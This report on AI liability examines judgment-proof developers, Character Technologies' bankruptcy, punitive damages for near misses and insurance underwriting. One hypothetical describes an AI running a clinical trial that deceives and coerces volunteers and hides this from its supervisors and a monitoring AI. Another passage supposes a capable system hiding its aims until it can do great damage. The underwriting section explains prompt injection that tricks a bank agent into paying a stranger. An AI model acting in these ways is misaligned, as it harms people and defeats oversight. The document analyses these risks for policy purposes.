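The economist T. Randolph Beard noticed in 1990 that limited assets can also push a company towards more care. Money that a company spends on precautions is money that its victims cannot take after an accident. If the company spends x in advance, it has only A − x left to lose, and its expected cost is

x + p(x)(A − x)

which is the same as (1 − p(x))x + p(x)A. Each dollar of precaution therefore costs the company only 1 − p dollars, because with probability p the dollar would have gone to victims anyway. If an accident has a 50% chance of happening, a dollar of care effectively costs 50 cents. In theory, the discount could even lead a company with few assets to take too much care.

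The discount is too small to offset the judgment-proof problem for rare catastrophes. If an accident has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a dollar of care still costs 99.9 cents. Trout notes that the discount also applies only to precautions that make an accident less likely.

### Evidence from hazardous industries

Nobody has measured how limited assets affect the care that AI developers take. The best evidence comes from industries where a company's pollution or poor working conditions can cost other people more than the company owns. Trout considers this evidence strong.

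Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), studied work that can make people ill many years later. A large company that does such work itself puts all its assets at risk. It can avoid this by leaving the work to a small separate company, which may have paid out its profits and closed by the time the workers fall ill. Ringleb and Wiggins therefore looked for growth in the number of small firms in the most hazardous industries. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability raised the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980. Hazardous industries differ from others in many ways, so some of this growth may have had other causes.

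Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) comes closer to an experiment. Oil and gas producers are supposed to plug their wells and clean up when they finish, but a small producer can go bankrupt and leave the work to the state. In the early 2000s Texas began requiring producers to post bonds, usually between $25,000 and $250,000 depending on how many wells they had. The company that issues a bond pays if the producer doesn't, so it charges risky producers more or refuses them. Boomhower used state records to compare producers before and after the change. About one in twenty left the industry almost at once. They were mostly small and had worse environmental records than the rest. The small producers that stayed cut their oil output by a few per cent, and their environmental records improved sharply. The largest producers had enough assets that they already expected to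 pay for their own damage, and their output hardly changed, as the theory predicts.

The two studies suggest that companies respond to limited liability in how they organise themselves and how carefully they work. But the Texas result may not carry over to AI catastrophes. Abandoned wells are common and cheap enough for a bond issuer to predict the cost, whereas there is no claims history for rogue AI systems. The reorganisation that Ringleb and Wiggins found would be easier to copy. A large AI company could let a thinly funded subsidiary or partner release its riskiest products. One way for victims to reach the larger company's assets is a claim like the one in *Garcia*, which treated Google as the maker of a component.

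### Which AI developers could pay

Trout asked in 2025 which developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company.

| Developer | Finances in mid-2025 | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| **Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft** | Net assets and yearly revenue each in the hundreds of billions | Almost certainly |
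| **xAI** | Valued at $80 billion; backed by Elon Musk, then worth about $374 billion | More likely than the other startups |
| **OpenAI** | Valued at $300 billion; lost about $5 billion in 2024 | Unclear: it would need new money from investors |
| **Anthropic** | Valued at about $60 billion; revenue running at about $2 billion a year | Probably not, unless it could raise more money |
| **Scale AI, Cohere, Mistral, Imbue** | Revenue from under $10 million to about $0.9 billion a year | Probably not |

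The entry for xAI depends on Musk's willingness to rescue the company. Shareholders are not normally liable for a corporation's debts, so a court could not simply order him to pay.

OpenAI and Anthropic have grown so fast that their entries are out of date. In September 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*). A month earlier, Reuters had reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Neither figure measures cash on hand, but a $20 billion liability now looks much less likely to ruin either company.

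A developer that can pay $20 billion could cover only a tenth of the loss in the example above. A startup's valuation is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because it reflects the profits that investors expect, and these could vanish after a disaster. Trout points out that most of a startup's assets are software, reputation and the knowledge of its staff, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy. The staff can also leave for a competitor, since California does not enforce noncompete agreements.

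Trout had earlier argued that being judgment-proof was the industry's main problem, but to his surprise, he changed his mind. The model counts only a company's current assets, while its managers also care about future profits and things other than money. He asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently. His intuition about two executives is weak evidence, but the argument behind it is reasonable. If managers think a disaster is very unlikely, or worry more about falling behind a competitor, putting more of their company's money at stake will not change their behavior much. Trout still thinks the problem is real for smaller startups.

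### The bankruptcy of Character Technologies

Character Technologies, the company that Megan Garcia sued over her son's suicide, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its blog post *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). When it filed, it estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each.

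The lawsuits were only part of the company's trouble. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reported that the company was also losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mainly because of spending on computing power and staff. Losses at that rate would use up $100 million in about a year, even without an adverse verdict.

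In early December the company announced the results of its auction. Disney would pay $20 million for a licence to some of its technology, and a new company, Smirks and Pangs, would take over the app, the brand and the AI models. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) valued the Smirks and Pangs bid at over $32 million, but only $24.7 million of that was cash, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Together the two sales would raise $44.7 million in cash for everyone with a claim on the company, including lenders, suppliers, state governments and injured families. On 3 December, before the judge had approved the sales, state attorneys general asked for the sale hearing to be delayed by a week (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

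Much of the company's value had already left with its staff. According to *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, on the Swedish business site Realtid, 66 of the company's 86 employees had moved to Disney, which was expected to pay them $180 million over three years. That is four times the cash from the sales, and the company's creditors have no claim on those salaries. Representatives of 41 states objected that the hiring had put off other bidders. Trout had identified this weakness in startups whose main asset is their staff.

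The company also asked the court to let it sell its assets free of existing claims. A buyer could then keep running the app without taking on the old lawsuits, and claimants would have to seek payment from the sale proceeds. Disney and the former employees wanted releases from liability too, but the judge did not grant them at that stage. The Supreme Court restricted such releases in 2024, when it rejected a bankruptcy plan for Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. The plan would have protected Purdue's owners from lawsuits without the claimants' consent. It might have paid as little as $3,500 to a person with a potentially deadly addiction linked to a Purdue prescription, according to the *Michigan Law Review* article *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*.

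The Character Technologies case is good evidence that a well-known AI company can become unable to pay for even a modest number of serious injuries. It does not show that the company took less care because it had little to lose. A year before the filing, the company had announced that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. The families who had already settled probably benefited from having Google as a rich co-defendant.

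### Finding more money

One proposal, "shared residual liability", would have frontier developers together cover the damages that a responsible member of the group could not pay (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, uses a similar kind of formula to charge banks.

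Victims would receive more money under such a scheme, but the careless company would still lose no more than its own assets. Its incentive to take care would increase only if the other members, who would pay for its mistakes, could inspect its work and press it to change. Because those members are also its competitors, the company might not want them to inspect its work, and they might welcome a reason to slow it down.

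No pool of companies could cover the largest disasters. A reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's online summary of his research, suggested spreading liability among everyone involved. Weil replied that this would increase the largest loss they could cover by less than a factor of ten. Spreading liability would not help at all if the catastrophe left no working courts or no one to sue.

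### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes holding developers strictly liable for certain harms. Courts would also add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system caused a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. These punitive damages would stand in for the damages that no court could collect after an actual catastrophe.

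His aim, as he puts it in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. The size of the charge follows from this. Let q be the chance of a catastrophe, H the harm it would do, n the chance of a near miss and D the punitive damages for each near miss. The developer's expected payment, nD, has to equal the expected harm, qH, so

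D = (q/n)H

If a near miss is 1,000 times more likely than a $1 trillion catastrophe, and the same precautions prevent both, the developer should pay $1 billion for each near miss, a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost.

Punitive damages for near misses can fully correct the developer's incentive in the earlier example. The developer has $20 billion, so it would leave $180 billion of a $200 billion loss unpaid. Suppose the same flaw has a 10% chance each year of causing a near miss, which makes a near miss 100 times as likely as the catastrophe, and that the precaution halves both chances. The punitive damages should be a hundredth of $180 billion, or $1.8 billion. The precaution then saves the developer another 5% of $1.8 billion, or $90 million a year, in addition to the $10 million it saved before. The total of $100 million a year equals the precaution's value to society.

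In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) illustrates the idea with an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages, in addition to $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

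This example leaves out how likely the near miss was. A charge of $2 billion is right if a system like this was almost certain to cause a near miss. If the chance was only 10%, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million for a risk that Weil values at $2 billion. Under the formula above, the charge would then be $20 billion.

The company must also be able to pay the punitive damages. If it has $20 billion and the possible catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, it can pay them only if near misses are at least 50 times more likely than the catastrophe. Damages of $1 billion would threaten a company the size of Character Technologies no more than damages of $100 million. Partly for this reason, Weil also wants legislatures to require liability insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities.

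### Estimating a risk that did not materialise

A jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. In the clinical-trial case, two sincere expert witnesses might put the chance at 0.02% and 2%. Punitive damages would be $200 million under the first estimate and $20 billion under the second.

Weil accepts that estimating these risks is hard but replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, if only implicitly, because someone has to decide which precautions are worth their cost. A jury would at least make its estimate after a particular system had failed in a particular way, whereas a regulator has to write rules before anything has gone wrong. He has encouraged safety researchers to develop better ways to estimate them.

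The reply is only partly convincing, because some policies require much less precise estimates than others. If a precaution costs $1 million a year and halves the chance of a $1 trillion loss, a regulator can require it without knowing whether the yearly chance is 0.02% or 2%. Even at 0.02%, the precaution prevents an expected $100 million in losses a year. The jury, however, needs a specific number because the award depends on it. Overestimates and underestimates might balance out over many cases, but near misses of this kind may be rare, and an award that is much too high could bankrupt a reasonably careful company.

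### Limits on punitive damages in American law

American courts could not easily adopt Weil's plan. They normally award punitive damages only when the defendant acted maliciously or recklessly. This requirement would exclude most AI accidents, and certainly those where the claimant relies on strict liability. Weil thinks state courts have the power to drop it, but in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* he calls this a big thing to ask of them. Courts could not easily make an exception for AI alone, so the change would also affect punitive damages in other cases.

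The Supreme Court has also limited the size of these awards under the Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) it said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be acceptable. Under the formula, the participants in Weil's clinical trial would receive $10 million in compensation and $2 billion in punitive damages, a ratio of 200 to 1. A limit of nine to one would reduce the punitive damages to $90 million, less than 5% of that amount. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case, which would include the imagined victims of a catastrophe.

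Weil writes that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on risks that never materialised. *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993) comes fairly close. The Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times as large as the compensatory award, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more if it had succeeded. But the defendant had acted in bad faith, and the decision came before the stricter rulings of the 2000s.

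For these reasons, Weil thinks that a legislature is more likely than a court to bring about the change. A statute would also give developers advance notice of the new liability, whereas a court can announce a rule only when a suitable case arrives, which may be too late if AI advances quickly. But a statute could not remove the constitutional limits. A legislature might get around them by making the developer pay a risk-based charge to the state, although this would resemble a tax or a regulatory fine more than a tort lawsuit.

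### Whether the charge would hold back useful AI

Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. They worried, among other things, that strict liability might hinder innovation. AI can benefit people who never pay for it, so a developer that must pay for all the harm but captures only part of the benefit may build too little.

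Weil answers that governments should reward those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Excusing developers from liability is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it gives the most to the companies that create the most risk. He also argues that liability hinders innovation less than regulation does for the same reduction in risk, since each developer can look for its own cheapest way to make a system safer. Both arguments are sound if juries set damages roughly accurately. If damages were far too high, developers would abandon useful systems along with dangerous ones.

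### Disasters that arrive without a warning

The plan depends on near misses, and some catastrophes may not be preceded by any. An AI system capable enough to hide its aims might behave well until it could do enormous damage. Weil suggests that the system in the clinical-trial example may have revealed itself early because it had narrow goals or a poor grasp of its situation. A more capable system with the same flaw might not reveal itself so soon.

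The rarer near misses are, the larger the charge for each one must be. If a near miss is no more likely than the $1 trillion catastrophe, the charge is $1 trillion, which nobody can collect. A company will also not pay to avoid the damages if its managers are confident, even wrongly, that no near miss will reach a court.

Weil concedes in a reply to a reader that the plan can deter large incidents only when they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. He doesn't think there are strong reasons to expect disasters without warning, but there is little evidence either way. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer would charge for the risk from the day of release, before any accident.

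### Preventing the near miss but not the catastrophe

A large charge for near misses gives developers a reason to prevent them by whatever method is cheapest. In the clinical-trial case, the developer could have a nurse phone every volunteer to confirm their consent. That would stop this harm and avoid the $2 billion charge, but the system would be as prone to deceive people as before. The developer would also lose an early sign that something was wrong with the system.

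Weil would make the charge depend on what he calls elasticity, which is how much the risk of catastrophe falls when a developer reduces the smaller harm. Punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm also reduced the uninsurable risk. Weil wants the formula to put "heavy weight" on this. For example, the best way to prevent deceptive recruitment might be to build systems that do not deceive people. That would also make the catastrophe less likely, so the developer should pay the full charge. If the best way is instead a phone call from a nurse, the charge should be small, because the call would do little to prevent the catastrophe.

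The condition removes much of the reward for superficial fixes, but it also limits the plan's effect on any catastrophe whose near misses are easy to prevent separately. The developer in the second case pays a small charge, makes the phone calls and has no new reason to work on deception. A court would also have to estimate the elasticity. This is probably harder than estimating the risk, because the elasticity depends on how precautions the developer never took would have affected a catastrophe that never happened.

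Developers might also try to keep near misses out of court. A company facing $2 billion in punitive damages would have a strong reason to settle with the hundred participants before a jury hears about the risk of catastrophe. The participants' lawyers would know this and demand a high price, so the company would still pay for some of the risk. But if the settlement were confidential, other developers and the public might never learn how the system failed.

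### Harms with nobody to sue

A developer can make a catastrophe more likely in ways that would not give anyone a legal claim against it. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model that anyone can download and modify. If terrorists use a modified version to build a biological weapon, a court might hold Meta liable. But Chinese developers might also learn from the model and catch up, leading OpenAI to release its next system with less testing. If that system hurt someone, no court would hold Meta liable for the injury.

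Lawsuits also have little power over developers in countries that do not enforce American judgments. Even a developer that expects to pay for all the harm from a security breach may be unable to keep out a foreign government's hackers. Weil accepts that these problems may require direct regulation of openly published models and government help with cybersecurity.

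## Underwriting: how insurers set conditions on AI systems

Underwriting is an insurer's decision about whether to cover a company, at what price and on what conditions. It requires the insurer to judge an AI system before the system has hurt anyone, whereas courts judge it afterward. The insurer's terms also matter to victims, because liability insurers by some estimates make 90% of all payments to tort victims, as Trout notes. A developer that expects its insurer to pay has less to fear from a lawsuit, so how much liability affects its products depends partly on what the insurer asks for in return.

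*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) describes in detail how insurers could underwrite AI agents. Trout and some of his co-authors work at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and others work at the insurers QBE and Generali and the insurance broker Aon, all of which would gain if more businesses bought AI insurance. The other co-authors include researchers at universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they do not all endorse every claim. Much of what follows is the group's plan for a market that barely exists yet.

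### From the application to the claim

Suppose a bank wants insurance for an AI agent that answers customers' questions and can move money between accounts. The underwriter asks whether the agent deals with customers or only with staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, and how closely people supervise it. Trout and colleagues also want underwriters to find out who manages the risk and whether that person can explain the main safeguards. One such safeguard is the "rule of two", which says an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and sending information out or making important changes.

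The bank's agent has all three, so a criminal could hide instructions in a message and trick the agent into sending money to a stranger. To get insurance, the bank might have to make an employee approve every transfer, a design change that would come from a questionnaire alone.

Insurers that use questionnaires depend on accurate answers. In Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*, David Halbreich, a lawyer for policyholders, discusses what happens when an application becomes part of the policy and an insurer uses a wrong answer to refuse a claim. He advises companies to negotiate terms under which only knowing and important misstatements count. He also points out that a risk manager can vouch for a company's written AI policies more easily than for whether staff follow them. This is good advice for the client, but it leaves the insurer with assurance only about what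 the policies say.

Tests give the underwriter better evidence. Trout and colleagues recommend four kinds.

| Test | What the tester does | What it might reveal about the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark** | Runs a standard set of tasks, so that scores are comparable across models | The underlying model makes more factual errors than its rivals |
| **Performance evaluation** | Simulates the agent's normal work | The agent quotes the wrong fee in one conversation out of 200 |
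| **Red teaming** | Tries to make the agent misbehave | A patient attacker can get it to pay a stranger |
| **Chaos testing** | Breaks one part of the system on purpose | The agent keeps making transfers when another program feeds it false balances |

Insurers want red teams to hold long conversations with an AI agent, because a model that refuses a harmful request at first may comply by the tenth message.

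The test results then feed into the price. Simplified a little, their formula is

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of a claim, and exposure is how much the company uses the system. The adjustments account for the system's design, the industry and the chance of correlated losses (many claims at once from a single cause).

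Suppose the bank's agent handles a million conversations a year, one in 100,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $50,000. The expected loss is $500,000. If the adjustments raise this by half and the insurer wants a 25% margin, the premium is $1 million. A filter that prevents 30% of the failures would cut the premium by $300,000, so the bank should buy it if it costs $200,000 a year. But many insurers estimate exposure from a company's revenue or size. If the bank's insurer does this and ignores the filter, the bank saves nothing on its premium. Cyber insurers already give discounts of up to 25% for good security, so pricing that accounts for safeguards is feasible.

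An insurer can also exclude particular losses. Trout and colleagues suggest excluding those caused by a fault in the underlying model, because three developers supply over 80% of the market and one fault could produce thousands of claims. To apply this exclusion, someone has to work out whether a false answer came from the model or from the bank's own software, perhaps by running the same prompt on the model alone, so the bank has to keep detailed logs. The exclusion also has a drawback for safety, because an insurer that never pays for model faults has little reason to press the developer for a better model.

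Other conditions apply throughout the policy. The insurer might require new tests every quarter and a full audit every year, and give the bank time to fix any problems. If the bank did not fix them, it would face a higher premium or lose its cover. Eventually, model developers might tell insurers which model version a customer uses and whether the customer has switched off the content filters, which would be less work for everyone.

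After an accident, the insurer investigates before it pays. If a bank had promised that an employee would approve transfers, then stopped requiring approval to save time, the insurer might refuse the claim. The insurer can also require a technical report on what went wrong and use the findings to change what it requires of future customers.

Strict claims handling can backfire, though. Directors' and officers' cover protects executives from personal liability. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes deny this cover because of a safety problem that staff had reported internally, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Executives who feared this would have a reason to discourage such reports, much as the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits could discourage monitoring.

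### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance can make companies less careful, which economists call moral hazard. In the earlier example, a $5 million precaution lowers strangers' expected losses by $10 million a year. Suppose the law makes the developer pay for 60% of those losses. Without insurance, the precaution saves the developer $6 million, so it takes the precaution. If it insures 90% of its liability at a fixed premium, the precaution saves it only $600,000, which is less than the precaution costs, so it no longer takes it.

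The insurer can undo this by checking for the precaution and cutting the premium by the $5.4 million it expects to save in claims. The developer again gains $6 million from the precaution, but this only restores the incentive it had before it bought insurance.

Trout uses this point to explain when insurance makes companies more careful than they would be without it. Uninsured companies may already take too little care because they have few assets, face intense competition or are overconfident. Insurance reduces their care further through moral hazard, but increases it through the insurer's pricing, inspections, conditions and research. If the increase is larger than the reduction, insurance has what he calls a "net regulatory effect". This can happen only if something was already distorting the company's decisions and the insurer is in a better position to correct it.

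Insurance can give a developer a reason to take a precaution even when its managers underestimate the risk. Suppose they think an accident is ten times less likely than it really is. Without insurance, they would value the precaution at $600,000 and turn it down. An insurer with an accurate estimate would still offer them $5.4 million off the premium for taking it, which is more than the precaution costs. But the managers would also think the insurance was overpriced, and might not buy it unless the law required them to.

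Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt third parties. He sees less room for improvement in product accidents, except that insurers can certify a product's safety when buyers cannot judge it themselves, pay for research that benefits a whole industry, and protect an industry's shared reputation.

An insurer can also make money without reducing harm. If it turns away the riskiest companies, its claims fall, but those companies may carry on uninsured or buy from a less careful insurer.

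### Silent coverage and the new exclusions

Most AI insurance in 2026 involves few of the steps that the bank went through. More than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry falls under silent coverage, meaning policies that neither mention nor exclude AI losses, according to Aon figures reported by Hindustan Times. An insurer that has not asked about a customer's AI systems cannot price their risks or require safeguards, so nothing offsets the moral hazard that silent coverage creates.

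Underwriters may also overestimate how well policyholders manage AI risk. Trout and colleagues cite a survey at the Lloyd's of London insurance market in which nearly half of underwriters thought their policyholders managed it adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, and underwriters may have chosen better-run businesses, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

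Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from coverage instead of asking about it. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, a Verisk company that writes standard American policy wording, published optional exclusions for use from January 2026. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big "I", describes three of them.

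| Form | Policy it modifies | Harm it excludes if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|---|
| **CG 40 47** | Commercial general liability, the standard policy for claims by outsiders | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| **CG 40 48** | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| **CG 35 08** | Liability for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage |

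The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create "content or responses", which would include most chatbots and agents. For CG 40 47 to exclude a claim, the harm only has to arise out of generative AI or, in the wording given in National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, be "attributable to" it. Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* explains that a builder who used AI for a single cost estimate might lose cover for a later claim about that job.

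Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion applies to any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI by anyone. Hamilton's applies to claims "in any way involving" generative AI, according to Policyholder Pulse.

By 31 July 2026, the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage had found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in mid-2025. Rosanes reports that 2,369 of these were in force, across several kinds of policy. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* applies the same number to exclusions filed for general liability policies alone. Rosanes's description is probably right, because he gives the fuller breakdown.

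Neither number measures how many businesses have lost cover, because a record in force means only that an insurer may use the form in a particular state. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* calls such a form a "back-pocket tool" that underwriters apply case by case. AIG told reporters that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically. Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were using them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

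State regulators have rarely objected. Insuraviews, a data company, reviewed filings from the first months of 2026 and found that regulators had approved over 41% and rejected fewer than 1%. In July, Trout and colleagues put the approval rate at over 80%. Regulators may have decided more cases by then, or the two counts may cover different forms. Insuraviews also found that about 40% of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay when a loss is too large for the main policy. So insurers seem to be withdrawing early from the cover that matters most for severe accidents.

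Insurers can also change their coverage of AI without adding an explicit AI exclusion. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that they are narrowing definitions and revising standard wording separately in several kinds of policy. After an accident, a business may discover that its policies each cover part of the loss but together leave some of it uncovered.

Some evidence of rising danger comes from companies that sell AI insurance. The broker Gallagher reported that AI-related lawsuits rose 137% between 2024 and 2025, but Carrier Management points out that the data came from Testudo, which underwrites AI insurance.

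### What AI policies cover and leave out

A few insurers now offer affirmative cover, which expressly includes AI losses, either added to an existing policy or as a separate one. Before its launch, Testudo planned to cover financial loss, injury and property damage to third parties, as well as defamation, copyright infringement and unintended disclosure of data. But it would not initially insure companies that developed generative AI, sold it as a service or customised someone else's model, according to Big "I". The policy was for businesses that used other companies' systems, so its conditions could influence developers only through their customers.

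Bloomberg Law also found policies that cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. This condition gives a business a reason to keep track of its AI systems and think before using one for a new task. It could also delay a safety improvement, because a business that replaced its model mid-year might lose cover until the insurer agreed to the change. Bloomberg Law found other policies that exclude "black-box" systems, which the business cannot explain. Anthropic concedes in its stock market flotation documents that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". Read strictly, a black-box exclusion could remove cover for most of the systems the policy was meant to insure.

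### AIUC's standard

Certification could spare each insurer from designing its own tests. In 2025, AIUC published AIUC-1, a standard for businesses that build or use AI agents. To earn a certificate, a company must pass an audit of its safeguards and reach minimum scores in tests. Every quarter, evaluators repeat the tests and AIUC revises the standard.

Trout and colleagues compare how four standards deal with hallucination. AIUC-1 calls for specific safeguards, such as citations that users can see and a filter that checks answers against source material. The system must also pass an outside evaluation, in which someone other than the company sets the test and the pass mark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology names the problem and recommends ways to measure and reduce it, but its framework is voluntary. The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI has only a general requirement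 to check outputs. ISO 42001, an international management standard, doesn't mention hallucination and leaves organisations to define and document their own checks, so a company could meet it with a weak test.

AIUC-1 does not include controls for the developers of the underlying models, so a certificate provides little information about how a frontier developer trains or secures its systems. There has also been little time to find out whether certified agents cause fewer losses, because the standard dates only from 2025.

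AIUC also has a conflict of interest, since it writes the standard and sells insurance services that depend on it. Trout and colleagues disclose this and say that co-authors from outside AIUC reviewed the comparison for fairness but took no position on the standard's merits. They argue that insurers judge safety better than ordinary auditors do because insurers lose money when they misjudge it. This argument would be weaker for a company that earned fees from certificates while others paid the claims, since it would have less reason to fail an applicant.

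### Whom the conditions protect

Insurers care about the losses they have agreed to pay. First-party cover pays for damage to the policyholder's own data, systems or business. Liability cover pays for harm to customers and third parties who sue. The same underwriter may ask for safeguards against both kinds of loss.

| Condition | Who benefits most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Backups and a way to restore earlier versions** | The insured business | They limit the damage if an agent deletes the company's data |
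| **Lawyers and publicists on call** | The insured business | They reduce the cost of a crisis that has already happened |
| **Tests for false answers and a route to a human** | Customers | They catch bad advice before someone relies on it |
| **Filters for copyrighted or defamatory output** | Third parties | They prevent harm to people who never used the system |
| **Limits on an agent's access and powers** | All three groups | They make it harder for the agent to damage the company's systems or anyone else's |

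Liability insurers have a reason to protect strangers only if those strangers could successfully sue the policyholder. Trout and colleagues note that databases of AI incidents often include diffuse harms to society, which don't interest insurers because nobody can bring a claim for them. Insurers' conditions therefore tend to leave out the same harms that tort law does. If courts decide that OpenAI had no duty to warn the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, its insurers will have little financial reason to ask for a better warning system.

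Even when third parties can sue, an insurer may find it cheaper to improve the legal defence than the product, and may decide not to inspect the product closely. Testudo's planned policy covered many harms to third parties, but the company promised customers no invasive, time-consuming audits. The promise makes the policy easier to sell but gives Testudo less information about which safeguards to demand.

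### What an exclusion does to a deployer

An exclusion can encourage a deployer to improve safety by ending the moral hazard of silent coverage. A large retailer that has to pay for its chatbot's mistakes may test the chatbot more carefully, keep a human in charge of important decisions, or demand that the developer share the cost of claims. Riedenstein (2025) argues in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* that insurers' retreat will encourage companies to adopt safety standards that researchers have long recommended with little success. Her examples are mostly advice from business figures on social media, which shows that some companies are thinking about safeguards but not that they have added any.

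The incentive would be stronger if a company could regain its cover by becoming safer. Big "I" reports that Insuraviews' presenters expect some insurers to exempt AI use from their exclusions if the company has disclosed it and an auditor can check it. A deployer would then have good reason to ask developers for logs and test results.

Many small businesses do not have that option. Trades Coverage found no standalone policy from a state-licensed insurer that would replace the cover contractors lose. Suppose a contractor with $200,000 in assets faces a possible $2 million claim over a design that AI helped to produce. The exclusion gives the contractor a reason to care about the first $200,000, which it would have to pay itself. If the accident happens, the victim bears the other $1.8 million, which an insurer might otherwise have paid. The contractor may not have noticed the exclusion. Rosanes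 says large construction companies employ people to watch for such changes, but smaller ones depend on their brokers.

Companies with more money can avoid the pressure in other ways. Fenwick suggests using a captive, an insurer that the company owns. A captive sets money aside for accidents, but it involves no outsider that risks its own money and insists on safeguards. Brokers can also help clients avoid exclusions. Marsh, the largest broker, told insurers in 2026 that it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer excluded AI. If enough insurers give in, silent coverage and its moral hazard will survive.

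### Electrical goods, cars and anaesthesia

Supporters of regulation by insurance can point to several industries that became much safer while insurers were promoting safety. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement insurers caused.

Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, which was causing fires. Its mark of approval became a common requirement for insurance and for sale in shops, and building codes later made some of its standards compulsory. Trout and colleagues give the example of a device that cuts the power when a damaged wire sparks. Underwriters Laboratories issued a standard for it in 1996, and the American electrical code required it from 1999. Government engineers estimated that it could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell by roughly 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about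 46,000 in 2019. Wiring and appliances also changed over those years, and the law enforced the standard, so these figures do not isolate the insurers' contribution.

Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests vehicles and publishes ratings. The risk of serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from model years 2010–2016 than in those from 1995–1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of this to manufacturers changing their designs to improve their ratings. Deaths per mile driven fell by about 90% over the twentieth century, but better roads, seat belts, medicine and regulation contributed too. The ratings work mainly by informing car buyers, who want to survive a crash. AI developers have no comparable reason to compete on ratings of how well they protect third parties.

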